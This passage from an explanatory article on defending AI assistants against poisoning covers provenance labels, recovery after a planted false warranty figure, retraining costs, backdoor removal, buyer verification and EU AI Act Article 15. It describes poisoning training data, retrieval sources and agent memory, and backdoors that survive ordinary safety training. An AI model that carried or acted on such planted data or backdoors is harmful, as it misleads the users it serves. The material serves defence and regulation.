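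Louck wrote both the benchmark and the versions of the competing defences, so the comparison may favour the new rule. The zero also follows largely from the design once the labels are correct. Louck assumes they are, but getting them right is the difficult part in a real system. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, its output will have the wrong label, which is why the rule requires a second source. If an attacker uses an editor's password to change the retailer's warranty page, the false number will look like the retailer's own information.

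The rule also doesn't stop an agent from repeating a planted falsehood in conversation. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence tested. The origin labels can at least let the agent show a user where a claim came from.

### What recovery costs

Suppose someone puts a false number on the retailer's warranty page on 3 May and an employee notices on 20 May. With a version history, an editor can restore the old page in a minute. The software then has to update the search index and any saved copies, or the assistant may keep finding the false number. The retailer also needs to warn the customers who received it. If its logs record which pages the assistant used for each answer, the retailer can find those customers. Otherwise, it may have to contact everyone who used the chat in those 17 days.

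If an agent saved the number in its memory, the retailer could restore the memory as it was on 2 May but would lose 17 days of genuine notes. If memory entries were labelled with their origin, software could delete only those derived from the page. Deleting just the first note could leave copies behind.

Retraining costs depend mostly on which stage was poisoned. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. On a chip that manages 400 trillion calculations a second and costs 2 pounds an hour, two examples would be:

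| Training to repeat | Parameters | Tokens | Time on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 support chats of 500 tokens | 8 billion | 50 million | 1.7 hours | About £3 |
| Pre-training the largest model in the 250-document study | 13 billion | 260 billion | 14,000 hours | About £28,000 |

The retailer could easily afford to repeat its fine-tuning. Most of the expense would be staff time spent finding the poisoned chats and testing the new model. It would also need to have kept the original model and a record of which chats it used. Pre-training a flagship model costs vastly more than the second example, and only the developer has the data to do it.

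Repairing a poisoned model may be faster than replacing it. OWASP describes a method called selective amnesia, which trains the model on randomly labelled data to erase both the backdoor and its normal task, then retrains it on the normal task. The method was about 30 times faster than training from scratch, but it was tested on MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits, so the result is weak evidence of how long the method would take on a language model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that specialised training has made removing backdoors from language models more effective, even when the trigger is unknown. But specialised training doesn't guarantee that a model is clean, and ordinary safety training does not dependably remove backdoors.

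### What a buyer can verify

Most organisations use a model that somebody else trained. What they can check depends on whether they download the model or rent it through an API:

| Question | Downloaded model | Rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the file the supplier released? | Yes, by checking its hash or signature | No, the buyer never receives the file |
| Does the file contain malicious code? | Partly, with scans and a test on an isolated computer | Not applicable, as the supplier runs it |
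| Does it do the buyer's ordinary tasks well? | Yes, by testing | Yes, by testing, though the supplier may later change the model |
| Does it have a backdoor? | Partly, with a scanner | Hardly at all, beyond trying possible triggers |
| Was its training data clean? | No, unless the supplier released all of it | No |

A buyer can reduce the risk from malicious code by choosing a file format that stores only parameters and can't run programs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new version before use.

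A buyer has to rely on the supplier's word about the training data. The NSA advises buyers to ask for a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier could honestly sign it after failing to find 250 planted documents. The request is still worthwhile because it lets the buyer ask how the supplier filtered its data and what evidence it has that the filter works.

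Suppliers can also provide an AI bill of materials, which lists a model's components, data sources and versions. OWASP warns that such a list "blocks nothing until an organization builds a gate" that uses it. For example, the retailer's software could refuse to load any model whose hash is not on the list. If researchers later found poison in a public dataset, the retailer could check the list to see whether its model had used that dataset, provided the supplier had listed it.

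### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to address poisoning. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs.

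The article doesn't require a minimum detection rate or a particular method. It specifically mentions training data but not retrieval collections or an agent's memory, although the general duty to resist unauthorised changes to outputs seems broad enough to cover both. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in these provisions and call for closer links between the law's terms and machine-learning research.

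These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems in certain sensitive fields, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products covered by certain safety laws. The European Union postponed both dates in an amending law in 2026:

| High-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

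*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the sensitive fields. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

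The amended law also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. This could give some buyers a stronger claim to information about training data, though the law doesn't expressly entitle them to inspect the data.

The fictional retailer's shopping assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, because answering questions about kettles and paying small refunds don't fall within any of those fields. If the retailer used a similar model to rank job applicants in the EU, that system probably would count, and its provider would have to consider whether someone could have poisoned the CVs and hiring decisions the model was trained on.
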